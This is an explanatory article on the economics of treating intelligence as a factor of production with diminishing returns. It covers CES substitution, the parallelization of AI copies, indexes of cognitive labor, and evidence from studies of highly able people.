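# Intelligence as a Factor of Production with Diminishing Marginal Returns

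## What does it mean to call intelligence a factor of production?

A factor of production is an input, such as labor, land or capital, that producers combine with other inputs to make output. When a producer adds more of one factor and keeps the others fixed, each addition usually raises output by less than the one before. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed thinking about intelligence this way in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about how quickly very capable AI could improve the world. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. If AI makes intelligence abundant, he argues, we need to find out which other inputs will then be scarce.

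The AI Amodei has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, run as millions of copies and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He kept this definition in a later, darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. By "intelligence" he means a general ability to solve problems across many domains, one that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He leaves open whether that is one ability or several.

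Amodei expects the effect of such a system to fall between two extremes and to differ from task to task. At one extreme, superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within days or even seconds. He rejects this view because building hardware and running biological experiments take time, no matter how clever the people in charge are. At the other extreme, better-than-human intelligence adds very little because real-world data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

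### Five things that could hold intelligence back

Amodei offers a guess at the list of limiting factors:

- The outside world moves at its own speed: cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
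- Laws, habits and governments stand in the way of many things that work technically, and a well-behaved AI would respect at least some of those constraints.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on the speed of travel and on the energy it takes to erase a bit of information.

The comparison with planes fits some of these better than others. Money can buy more data or a second laboratory, much as it buys more planes, but no amount of spending can raise the speed of light or stop a chaotic system from being chaotic. The list therefore includes both scarce inputs and fixed features of the world, and the distinction matters a lot when we consider change over time.

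Amodei expects the limits to bind hardest at first and to loosen later, as intelligence makes it possible to work around them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the way clinical trials work, though physical laws would remain. He therefore guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, and that AI's work on improving AI will matter less than many people imagine.

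The economist Tyler Cowen replied the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he thought human imperfections and existing institutions and laws limit it more than Amodei allows. The two share a framework but disagree about how strong these limits are. Some economics helps show what they would have to measure to settle the disagreement.

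### Marginal product and the fixed saw

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when all other inputs stay fixed. OpenStax's *Production in the Short Run*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, illustrates this with lumberjacks who share one two-person saw. One lumberjack cuts down 4 trees, two cut down 10, three cut down 12, and four or five cut down 13. The marginal products are 4, 6, 2, 1 and 0. The second worker adds more than the first because the saw works much better with two people on it. Each further worker adds less because only minor tasks remain, such as oiling the saw's teeth or fetching water.

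The decline happens because the crew has only one saw. Economists define the short run as a period in which at least one input is fixed, and the long run as one in which all inputs can vary. A restaurant, for example, is in the short run until its lease expires. In the long run, the lumberjacks can buy more saws, which makes the third and fourth members of the crew useful again.

In Amodei's question, the marginal returns to intelligence are the extra output or progress from more, faster or better cognitive labor in a given task over a given time, with other inputs held fixed. Cognitive labor here means thinking work, whether people or AI systems do it. Amodei asks, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The timescale matters because a biology laboratory is limited to its existing microscopes over a week but can replace all of them over ten years.

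Economists have always taken thinking into account. OpenStax counts both physical and mental effort as labor, and a pizza maker has to know how long the pizza cooks as well as be strong enough to roll the dough. But each worker supplies both kinds of effort, so economists seldom had a reason to count them separately. AI gives them a reason, because it can multiply mental effort without adding physical effort. Amodei wrote that the closest economic research he knew of dealt with general purpose technologies, such as electricity, and the intangible investments that go with them.

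Others have since tried to fill the gap. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, opens with Amodei's passage and builds a model to quantify the marginal returns to intelligence in research. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the whole economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector.

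### How easily one input replaces another

When planes are scarce, extra pilots are useful only if they can help make up for the shortage. Two inputs are substitutes if a producer can readily use more of one to make up for less of the other, and complements if the producer cannot. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily producers can substitute one input for the other. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

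If thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to machinery and σ is 0.5, firms raise the ratio of thinking to machinery by only about 5 percent, and thinking's share of their spending falls. If σ is 2, they raise the ratio by about 20 percent, and thinking's share grows. If σ is 1, the shares stay the same. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is 0, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, such as one crew per plane, so an extra crew without a plane adds no output.

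Economists also use "complement" in a weaker sense, to mean that the marginal product of each input rises with the quantity of the other. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of models of AI and growth, note that this is usually assumed. Almost any two useful inputs meet this condition, including inputs with a σ of 2. Amodei speaks of factors "complementary to intelligence" without giving a σ, so we can't tell from his list alone how tight the limits are.

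### A worked example

The standard formula for combining inputs with a constant σ is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Let I be the quantity of intelligence, K the quantity of everything else, and Y output. With equal weights on the two inputs,

Y = [½ · I^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Many papers write the inner exponent as ρ, so σ = 1/(1 − ρ). In this example, I and K both start at 1, so output is also 1. K then stays at 1 while intelligence grows.

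If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/I + 1/K). Doubling intelligence raises output to 2/(½ + 1), or 4/3. As intelligence grows indefinitely, 1/I approaches zero and output approaches its upper limit of 2.

If σ is 1, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, here Y = √(I · K). In that case, doubling intelligence multiplies output by √2, about 1.41, and output has no ceiling.

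If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½ and Y = (½√I + ½√K)². Doubling intelligence raises output to about 1.46. For very large I, output is roughly a quarter of I, so it keeps rising roughly in proportion to I.

| Intelligence (other inputs fixed at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
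| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Without limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceiling of 2 comes from the equal weights. A more general version uses s, the share of total income that goes to intelligence at the start. In competitive markets each input earns its marginal product, so s is the marginal product of intelligence times its quantity, divided by output. In the example, s is one half.

To get the general ceiling, raise both sides of the formula to the power (σ−1)/σ. The right-hand side is now a sum of two terms, one for intelligence and one for everything else, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that input's share of income. When σ is below 1 the exponent on I is negative, so the intelligence term shrinks towards zero as I grows. Only the other term survives, and it made up a fraction 1 − s of the original sum. Undoing the power gives

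highest possible output ÷ initial output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)), for σ below 1.

With s and σ both at one half this is (½)^(−1), or 2, as before.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive the same expression for the American economy by asking what would happen if machines performed some group of tasks with infinite productivity. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent.

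They then try a much larger group, cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP, which is half of what the economy pays to labor. Output would rise by a factor of 1.14 if σ is 0.25, 1.5 if it is 0.5, and 3.38 if it is 0.75. Extending their calculation to a σ of 0.9 gives a factor of about 38, which is still a finite ceiling but allows for much more than modest change.

So σ matters a great deal, but the available estimates are for a different pair of inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3 on average, and newer work that finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. Kording and Marinescu use a capital-labor estimate from manufacturing for the elasticity between intelligence and physical work. That's a reasonable place to start, but labor in those studies includes both mental and physical work, and σ could be different for mental work alone.

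The formula also assumes that σ stays constant as intelligence rises from its present level to infinity. Trammell and Korinek point out that the true elasticity may vary with the proportions of the inputs and over time.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Discussions of Amodei's idea often conflate two claims that are separate in the example. The first is that each extra unit of intelligence adds less output than the last. The second is that output can never exceed some finite level, however much intelligence there is. Economists call the approach to such a level saturation.

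All three columns of the table show diminishing returns. Going from 1 unit of intelligence to 2 and then to 3 adds 0.33 and then 0.17 to output when σ is 0.5, 0.41 and then 0.32 when σ is 1, and 0.46 and then 0.41 when σ is 2. Output has a ceiling only when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the marginal product falls towards zero but output still grows without limit. When σ is 2, the marginal product falls from 0.5 but never below 0.25. The lumberjack example may be partly responsible for the confusion between diminishing returns and a ceiling, since its output both slows down and stops at 13 trees.

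Kording and Marinescu argue that the returns to intelligence saturate. They call this consistent with findings such as that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that each additional researcher contributes less to science. Both findings are signs of diminishing returns, but they fit a σ of 1 or 2 as well as they fit a σ of 0.5. The case for a ceiling therefore has to rest on the claim that physical inputs are true complements to thinking.

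Small experiments also won't easily distinguish the cases. A 1 percent increase in intelligence raises output by about half a percent in every column, because only the income share matters for small changes. Even doubling intelligence leaves output in the three cases within about 10 percent of each other. Multiplying it by a hundred raises output to about 2, 10 or 30 times its starting level, depending on the case. Modest gains from today's AI are therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about what a vast increase would do.

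The ceiling on output can also change, since it applies only in the short run, while K is fixed. If K doubles, the highest attainable output doubles too, because doubling every input in this formula doubles output. Amodei's claim that limits loosen over time can mean that AI helps people build more of the scarce input, as with the accelerator. It can also mean that AI finds a method that needs less of that input, as when cells in a dish replace animals, which would change the formula itself. Cowen's doubts about institutions apply to both cases, since someone has to approve the construction or accept the new method.

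The AI researcher François Chollet, in posts quoted on the blog Noahpinion, conjectured that intelligence itself has an upper bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which at some point leaves almost nothing to improve. That would limit how good a single mind can get, whereas the ceiling in the CES formula comes from K and holds even for unlimited intelligence. Even if Chollet is right about individual minds, cognitive labor could still grow a thousandfold through more copies or faster ones. The formula assumes that a thousand adequate thinkers can amount to the same "I" as one brilliant thinker.

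## Can cognitive labor be measured as a single quantity?

The CES formula represents intelligence as a single number, but cognitive labor can grow in three ways. A company can run more copies of an AI system, run each copy faster, or build a better system. This division comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three kinds of mind that would far outdo people. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't.

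A single number could measure all three if they substituted for each other at a constant rate. If ten copies always did as much as one copy running ten times as fast, we could count either as ten. The guide gives a case where they don't. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they think of a clever way to divide the search. If the job is to answer a thousand customers' questions, though, ten copies finish about as soon as one fast copy, because each question is a separate task.

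Copies therefore depend on work that can be divided, and they lose time to communication. Their advantage is variety, since ten people usually know more between them than any one of them does. Quality is even harder to convert. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply it by ten, because a system can be better in many different respects.

### What a hundred copies count for

A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research might not double its output, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time.

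Economists usually represent the loss from dividing work among many researchers with an exponent. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the rate of technological progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers and λ measures how well their work divides up. (A separate term allows for ideas getting harder to find.) If λ is 0.5, 100 copies of a researcher count as 100^0.5, or 10. The shortfall is the parallelization penalty, which economists also call "stepping on toes".

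| λ | What 100 copies count as | Copies needed to count as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.39 | 6 | about 370 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

The evidence does little to narrow this range. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined many published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, with some sign that journals favor certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labor input, the measure closest to adding copies.

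Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show why λ is hard to estimate. They fitted Jones's model to American data on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs doesn't explain, and estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. They could not rule out zero, which would mean the number of researchers makes no difference. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014, so the 67 years of data carry about as much information on λ as three independent observations would.

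They did better with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep public records, estimating λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. But the input there is the number of test games and other trials the project runs each day, not the number of people thinking about chess programs, so the estimate reflects the returns to experiments more than the returns to cognitive labor.

None of these figures comes from copies of an AI system, and it isn't clear whether they understate or overstate the value of adding copies. A field that doubles its staff may have to hire less able people, which makes extra researchers look less useful than they would be if everyone were equally good, whereas the thousandth copy of an AI system is as able as the first. Trammell adds that copies can start from the same context and share code and experiment logs, without years of education or onboarding.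 But copies also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell also doubts that any constant λ can hold for very large numbers of researchers. Even a λ of 0.2 implies that enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, which is absurd because they have to find, carry out and test improvements in several rounds. He argues that there is a ceiling on how many researchers a project can use at once, and that better tools for dividing and recombining work would raise it. He says researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period.

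### Trying again, and asking someone better

Copies can sometimes make up for a lack of quality. Suppose an AI system solves a certain problem on a fraction p of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, recognizes a correct answer. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, then 100 attempts produce at least one success 63 percent of the time. If p is one in a million, 100 attempts succeed about 0.01 percent of the time, and reaching 63 percent takes a million attempts. The exchange rate between copies and quality is therefore about 1/p attempts for each expected success, which ranges from a hundred to a million depending on the problem.

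The calculation can fail in two ways. A system that scores 1 percent on a set of problems might have a 1 percent chance on each, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the others, in which case a hundred attempts leave the score at 1 percent. The checker's accuracy matters just as much, and weak systems need a much better checker than strong ones do. If the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of incorrect answers, about half of the answers it accepts are right when 1 percent of attempts are correct, but only about one in 10,000 is right when one attempt in a million is correct.

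In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that models that measure all researchers in one unit imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, with good reason. The students can divide up the work, but they may have no reliable way to recognize an idea like Radford's even if one of them has it.

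Organizations have long dealt with differences in ability by passing harder problems to more able people. The economist Luis Garicano modeled such knowledge hierarchies in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to them. In this version, problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1, and a person with knowledge z can solve any problem of difficulty up to z. Each worker takes on one problem and asks a solver for help if stuck. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's working time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z.

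If workers have knowledge of 0.8, a solver has knowledge of 0.95 and h is 0.1, the solver can support 50 workers. Those workers would solve 40 problems on average on their own and 47.5 with help, so the solver adds 7.5, about as much as nine extra workers. If each request takes twice as long, the solver can support only 25 workers and adds 3.75, about as much as five extra workers. The solver's knowledge is the same, but its value, counted in workers, has halved because communication is slower. No number of workers at 0.8 can solve a problem of difficulty 0.9, so for that problem there is no exchange rate between workers and the solver.

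Copies of one AI system can't form this kind of hierarchy among themselves. Ide and Talamàs note that a firm never uses AI as both worker and solver, because an AI solver can solve exactly the same problems as an AI worker. In their model, a second attempt by an equally knowledgeable agent never helps, whereas in the repeated-attempts example it always does. Real problems presumably fall between these extremes, and the value of extra copies depends a great deal on which extreme they are closer to.

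Ability may also have more than one dimension. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models agents with two kinds of knowledge and assumes that solving a problem requires enough of both. AI has more of one kind than people do and less of the other, so each can solve some problems the other can't. Whether AI or people are more knowledgeable therefore depends on which problems they face.

### When unlike inputs can share one index

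Economists face the same difficulty when they add trucks to computers and call the total capital. In 1947 Wassily Leontief worked out when this is valid. Suppose output depends on the number of copies N, their speed s and other inputs K. We can replace N and s with a single index calculated only from them exactly when the rate at which they trade off doesn't depend on K. Economists call this condition separability.

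The number of copies of an AI and their speed can be combined into a single quantity. If a tenfold speedup lets every copy do ten times as much thinking (ignoring any waiting for experiments), effective effort is s · N^λ, where s is speed, N is the number of copies, and λ sets how quickly returns to extra copies diminish. If λ is 0.5, 100 copies provide as much effective effort as one copy running ten times as fast, regardless of the amounts of other inputs.

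But equipment can change λ, which would make an index based on the old value wrong. Trammell mentions a simulator of the production line, which would let the factory's engineers test many changes in parallel. If it raised λ from 0.5 to 0.75, the same 100 copies would be equivalent to a 32-fold speedup.

How well more copies can make up for lower quality also depends on how answers are checked. When a computer can check them at almost no cost, one copy of a system with a 1 percent success rate can replace 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-million rate. When people have to check them, the better system needs about 100 checks for each success and the worse one needs about a million, so the value of extra copies depends on how many people are free to check.

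Tadepalli's model of AI research allows a more direct test. It describes AI by the share of research tasks it can do at all, a, and by the amount of work it supplies on those tasks, X, in units of one human researcher. L is the number of human researchers. If we set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, the formula simplifies to

research output = 1 / (a²/X + (1 − a)²/L).

It applies when a is at most X/(X + L). Above that, people and AI are both fully useful and output is X + L.

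Suppose that a starts at one half and X at 10, and compare two upgrades. One doubles the amount of AI work, X, to 20. The other makes the AI more capable, raising a to three quarters. With one human researcher, output starts at 3.6. Doubling the AI work raises it to only 3.8, because that person still has half the tasks to do, while the more capable AI raises it to 8.4. With ten human researchers, output starts at 20. Doubling the AI work raises it to 26.7, but the more capable AI adds nothing, because there are already enough people for the tasks AI can't do.

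Which upgrade adds more therefore depends on how many people work alongside the AI, so no index based only on the AI's own features can rank the two upgrades correctly in both cases. Separability fails even in this simple model, which leaves out laboratories, data and all other inputs.

Economists had a similar dispute over how to measure capital in the 1950s and 1960s. Joan Robinson of the University of Cambridge asked what unit could measure a stock of looms, ships and blast furnaces. She argued that adding up their market values was circular, because those values depend on the rate of profit, which the theory was supposed to explain by the quantity of capital. Paul Samuelson of MIT conceded in 1966 that, contrary to the simple theory, a lower interest rate does not always lead firms to choose more capital-intensive methods.

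Economists still use capital indexes, which work tolerably well when the mix of equipment and its relative prices change slowly. A similar index would work poorly for AI, because AI's prices and abilities both change fast, and at different rates.

### Does intelligence have a unit?

In posts quoted on the blog Noahpinion, François Chollet calls it a misconception to treat intelligence as an "unbounded scalar stat, like height". He regards it as a conversion ratio with a best possible value, and compares a ratio near that value to a ball that can't get much rounder. The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog, offers one way to explain this limit. If intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, then even a perfect mind with unlimited computing power can't extract more than the data contain.

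Chollet is right that the IQ scale is unsuitable here. IQ tests rank people against each other, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average person, and an IQ of 10,000 would be meaningless, since it would be 660 standard deviations above average.

The lack of a natural unit is a weaker objection than it looks, because ordinary labor doesn't have one either. An hour of surgery and an hour of cleaning have little in common, but economists add them up by weighting each by its wage. This convention has the usual problems of an index, but it's useful.

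The claim that there is an upper bound is separate, and it could be true of some tasks and not others. Smith says that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to have lunch. He also quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of the outcome is chance. We can't infer from either example where the bound lies for designing a drug or a chip.

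Even where a bound exists, small improvements near it can matter a lot. If a job consists of many steps and any error ruins it (economists call this O-ring production), a worker who gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 of them without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, the figure is 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the run of steps ten times longer. A worker who seems close to Chollet's bound when measured on single steps may therefore seem far from it when measured on 500 in a row.

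Chollet accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools outside their heads. Smith disagrees. When people collaborate, they have to put what they know into words, and much knowledge can't be expressed that way. He argues that nobody at the German company Zeiss could write down how it makes its best mirrors, because the method consists of many small tricks spread across its employees. An AI system that received data from sensors throughout a factory might learn such tricks together.

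He also suspects that nature, like human language, contains regularities too diffuse for anyone to grasp or explain but not too diffuse for a machine to use. Beyond language, this is speculation. If he is right, what matters most about AI would count as memory and data handling and would not show up in a measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

### What we could measure instead

A practical measure might start from success per dollar. A cheap system might cost $1 an attempt and solve a problem 1 percent of the time, while an expensive one costs $50 and solves it 40 percent of the time. With a free and reliable checker, a success costs an average of $100 from the cheap system and $125 from the expensive one. On a harder problem, where the success rates are one in a million and 4 percent, it costs $1 million from the cheap system and $1,250 from the expensive one. The measure works well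 for each problem, but it can't establish which system provides more intelligence for the money in general.

Time saved is easier to relate to wages. If a job that takes someone ten hours takes four with AI, including the time spent checking, the AI has saved six hours. But time saved is undefined when AI does something that no person could have done, and it doesn't reflect improvements in quality. An expert and a beginner also save different amounts of time on the same job.

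Ide and Talamàs (2026) identify a subtler flaw in comparing a person and AI together with AI alone. Suppose AI can solve 60 percent of problems, a person could solve another 20 percent, and neither can solve the rest. The AI tries every problem first and passes on its failures, so the person solves half of the problems they receive. Now suppose the AI improves and solves 80 percent, the person could solve another 15 percent, and neither can solve the remaining 5 percent. The gap between the team and AI alone has narrowed from 20 points to 15, which makes the person look less useful, but the person now solves three quarters of the problems they receive. In the model, AI's time is plentiful and each problem takes the same amount of the person's time, so the marginal product of the person's work is this success rate, which has risen.

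A quality-adjusted price is the cost of reaching a fixed standard. Statisticians use such prices for computers, which would otherwise seem to have barely become cheaper. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after allowing for better hardware. The estimate comes from a small number of models over a short period, and estimates of this kind of progress differ by a factor of ten.

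The fixed standard is also a limitation, because it misses tasks that AI could not do before at any price. For those, Tadepalli turns to the time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. On the figures Tadepalli uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about 7-fold a year. Over two years, AI would have grown about 10-fold by the price measure and 47-fold by the time horizon. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things, but a model with a single "I" can use only one.

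Cognitive labor makes sense as a quantity once we fix the task. Tadepalli treats an AI that does a task outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at lower cost, which is much easier to accept for one task than for the whole of research. We also have to say whether the growth comes from copies, speed or quality, because a hundredfold increase in copies can count as anything from a 2.5-fold to a 100-fold increase in cognitive labor. Models that put all thinking into one sector, such as Kording and Marinescu's, assume that these differences average out. That is reasonable for small changes in a familiar mix of work, but much less so for a vast increase in one kind of AI.

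The exchange rate between copies and quality also depends on the time span. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but he argues that any one of them could eventually create the others, for instance if a large collective designed faster chips or a better mind. A hundred mediocre copies could not do this in a week, but they might build their own replacement over ten years, and the exchange rate would then depend on how good they are at AI research.

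## How much more do smarter people produce?

Any measure of cognitive labor has to account for quality, and most of the evidence on what extra quality is worth comes from studies of people. Schools and armies have tested a great many people, and researchers have followed some of them for decades. Kording and Marinescu cite part of this evidence to support their view that the returns to intelligence saturate.

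Test scores have no natural unit, so these studies can help show whether output stops rising at some level of ability, but not whether each unit of ability adds less than the one before. Suppose people who score 100, 115 and 130 on an IQ test produce 10, 20 and 25 units of output. The returns to IQ seem to diminish, but if we relabel the top score as 122.5, the three points lie on a straight line. If output is flat across a range of scores, though, it stays flat under any relabeling that keeps people in the same order.

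### Do the highest earners score highest?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared about 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test, taken at 18 or 19, with their later wages. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, the test covered verbal understanding, technical comprehension, spatial ability and logic, and the wage data ran from age 35 to 45. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. The researchers, quoted in Fortune (2023), attribute extreme success more to family resources or luck than to ability.

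The study shows how able people are at each wage, but the marginal returns to intelligence depend on how much people produce at each level of ability. To see how different these can look, suppose 900 average workers earn €30,000 each, 100 clever ones earn €60,000 each, and one worker in every hundred in both groups gets an extra €100,000 by luck. Nine of the ten people who now earn over €100,000 are average, while everyone who earns €60,000 is clever. Average ability falls at the top of the pay scale even though being clever adds €30,000 to anyone's pay.

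Similar data from Finland show no plateau. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) compared the military test scores and earnings of about 347,000 Finnish men, also at ages 35 to 45. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average test score at about the 60th percentile. The average was at about the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and at the 80th for those in the top 1 percent, so the slope became steeper where the Swedish one went flat. Terviö also found that average earnings rose across the whole range of test scores.

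Terviö can't explain why two such similar countries differ. The Swedish and Finnish data may separate earnings from capital income differently, or future top earners in Sweden may have tried less hard on the test. In the Finnish data, scores on a separate personality test, which covered traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation, have almost the same relation to earnings, and men who do well on one test tend to do well on the other. Some of the extra pay that goes with high cognitive scores may therefore be a reward for confidence. Neither country's data show that extra ability stops being useful, and the Finnish results suggest that it doesn't.

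### Gifted children

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began to select California schoolchildren with very high IQs and follow their careers. According to Nature (2016), the group produced only a few esteemed scientists. Terman had also turned away William Shockley, whose IQ of 129 was too low, and Luis Alvarez, both of whom later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. None of the children he selected won a Nobel, according to an article in the magazine Nautilus, which is skeptical of IQ.

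The story is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated Terman's selection of 1,528 children from a pool of 168,000 and found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate. Two laureates in 168,000 is a rate of one in 84,000. Even if the selected children had been ten times as likely as that to win, the expected number of laureates among them would have been only about 0.18, and about five in six such groups would have had none. Terman's results are therefore compatible with IQ having a large effect on the chance of winning a Nobel Prize, or no effect.

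The psychologist Julian Stanley thought that Terman would have identified Shockley and Alvarez with a good test of mathematical reasoning. Stanley later founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which gave 13-year-olds the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students about four years older. Ordinary school tests can't distinguish among very able children, who all get nearly everything right.

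In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) review how people with high test scores at 13 fared as adults. One analysis divided over 2,300 of them, all in the top 1 percent of ability, into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, members of the highest group were much more likely than members of the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific publication or an income in the top 5 percent. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering. They argue that studies which seemed to find one used tests that were too easy, samples too small, outcomes too common or a follow-up too short.

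Another 320 participants had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 percent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 percent of the general population. They were also about fifteen times as likely to earn a patent (15 percent compared with about 1 percent), but 85 percent of them never did.

Schooling could explain some of the differences, since high scorers may get into better universities. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, compared people with the same level of degree. Among 1,586 participants in the top 1 percent, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the early mathematics score, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow report similar results after allowing for the quality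 of the university. Differences in family, encouragement and interests could still matter. The participants had also come through talent searches, which attract children with attentive parents and schools. However, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a separate review, reports the same pattern in random samples.

SMPY also supports the view that ability has more than one dimension. In a group of 563 participants, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores at 13 accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of work they produced, and adding a test of spatial ability raised this to 18 percent. People who later held patents had tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while those who published in the humanities and social sciences had tended to be stronger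 in verbal reasoning.

### From Olympiad to theorem

Mathematics provides more direct evidence about research. Each year, the International Mathematical Olympiad gives teenagers from around the world the same six problems, scored out of 42 points. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and compared their scores with their later careers, controlling for country and year.

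Each extra point at the Olympiad went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Ten extra points, a little less than one standard deviation, went with roughly 30 percent more publications and 50 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. The relation showed no sign of leveling off, even though everyone who reaches the Olympiad is already exceptional.

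The gaps were widest for the rarest achievements. An Olympiad gold medalist with a doctorate in mathematics was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as a graduate of one of the ten best doctoral programs. Only about nine of the 4,710 participants won the medal, so this comparison rests on very few people, but the pattern was similar for invitations to speak at the field's main congress.

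An Olympiad score reflects training as well as talent, and it may also reflect enthusiasm. Only 22 percent of the participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so some of the link between scores and publications exists because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, not because they were more productive mathematicians. The effect may also differ in size in biology or engineering, where researchers spend much more of their time waiting for experiments.

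### Why pay and scientific output can disagree

In science, pay can be far less than the work is worth. A mathematician who proves a theorem, for example, can't charge everyone who uses it. An able person who chooses a university over a bank may produce more but earn less, which lowers average ability among top earners without making ability less useful. Pay could therefore level off as ability rises, even if discoveries increase steeply.

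Counts of scientific achievement can mislead in the other direction. At most four people win the Fields Medal every four years, so a slight lead over a rival can decide who gets one. If every mathematician became twice as good, mathematics would advance faster but the number of medals would stay the same. Patents also go to the winner of a race. If the runner-up would have made the same invention six months later, the winner has brought it forward by six months, which is worth much less than the whole invention.

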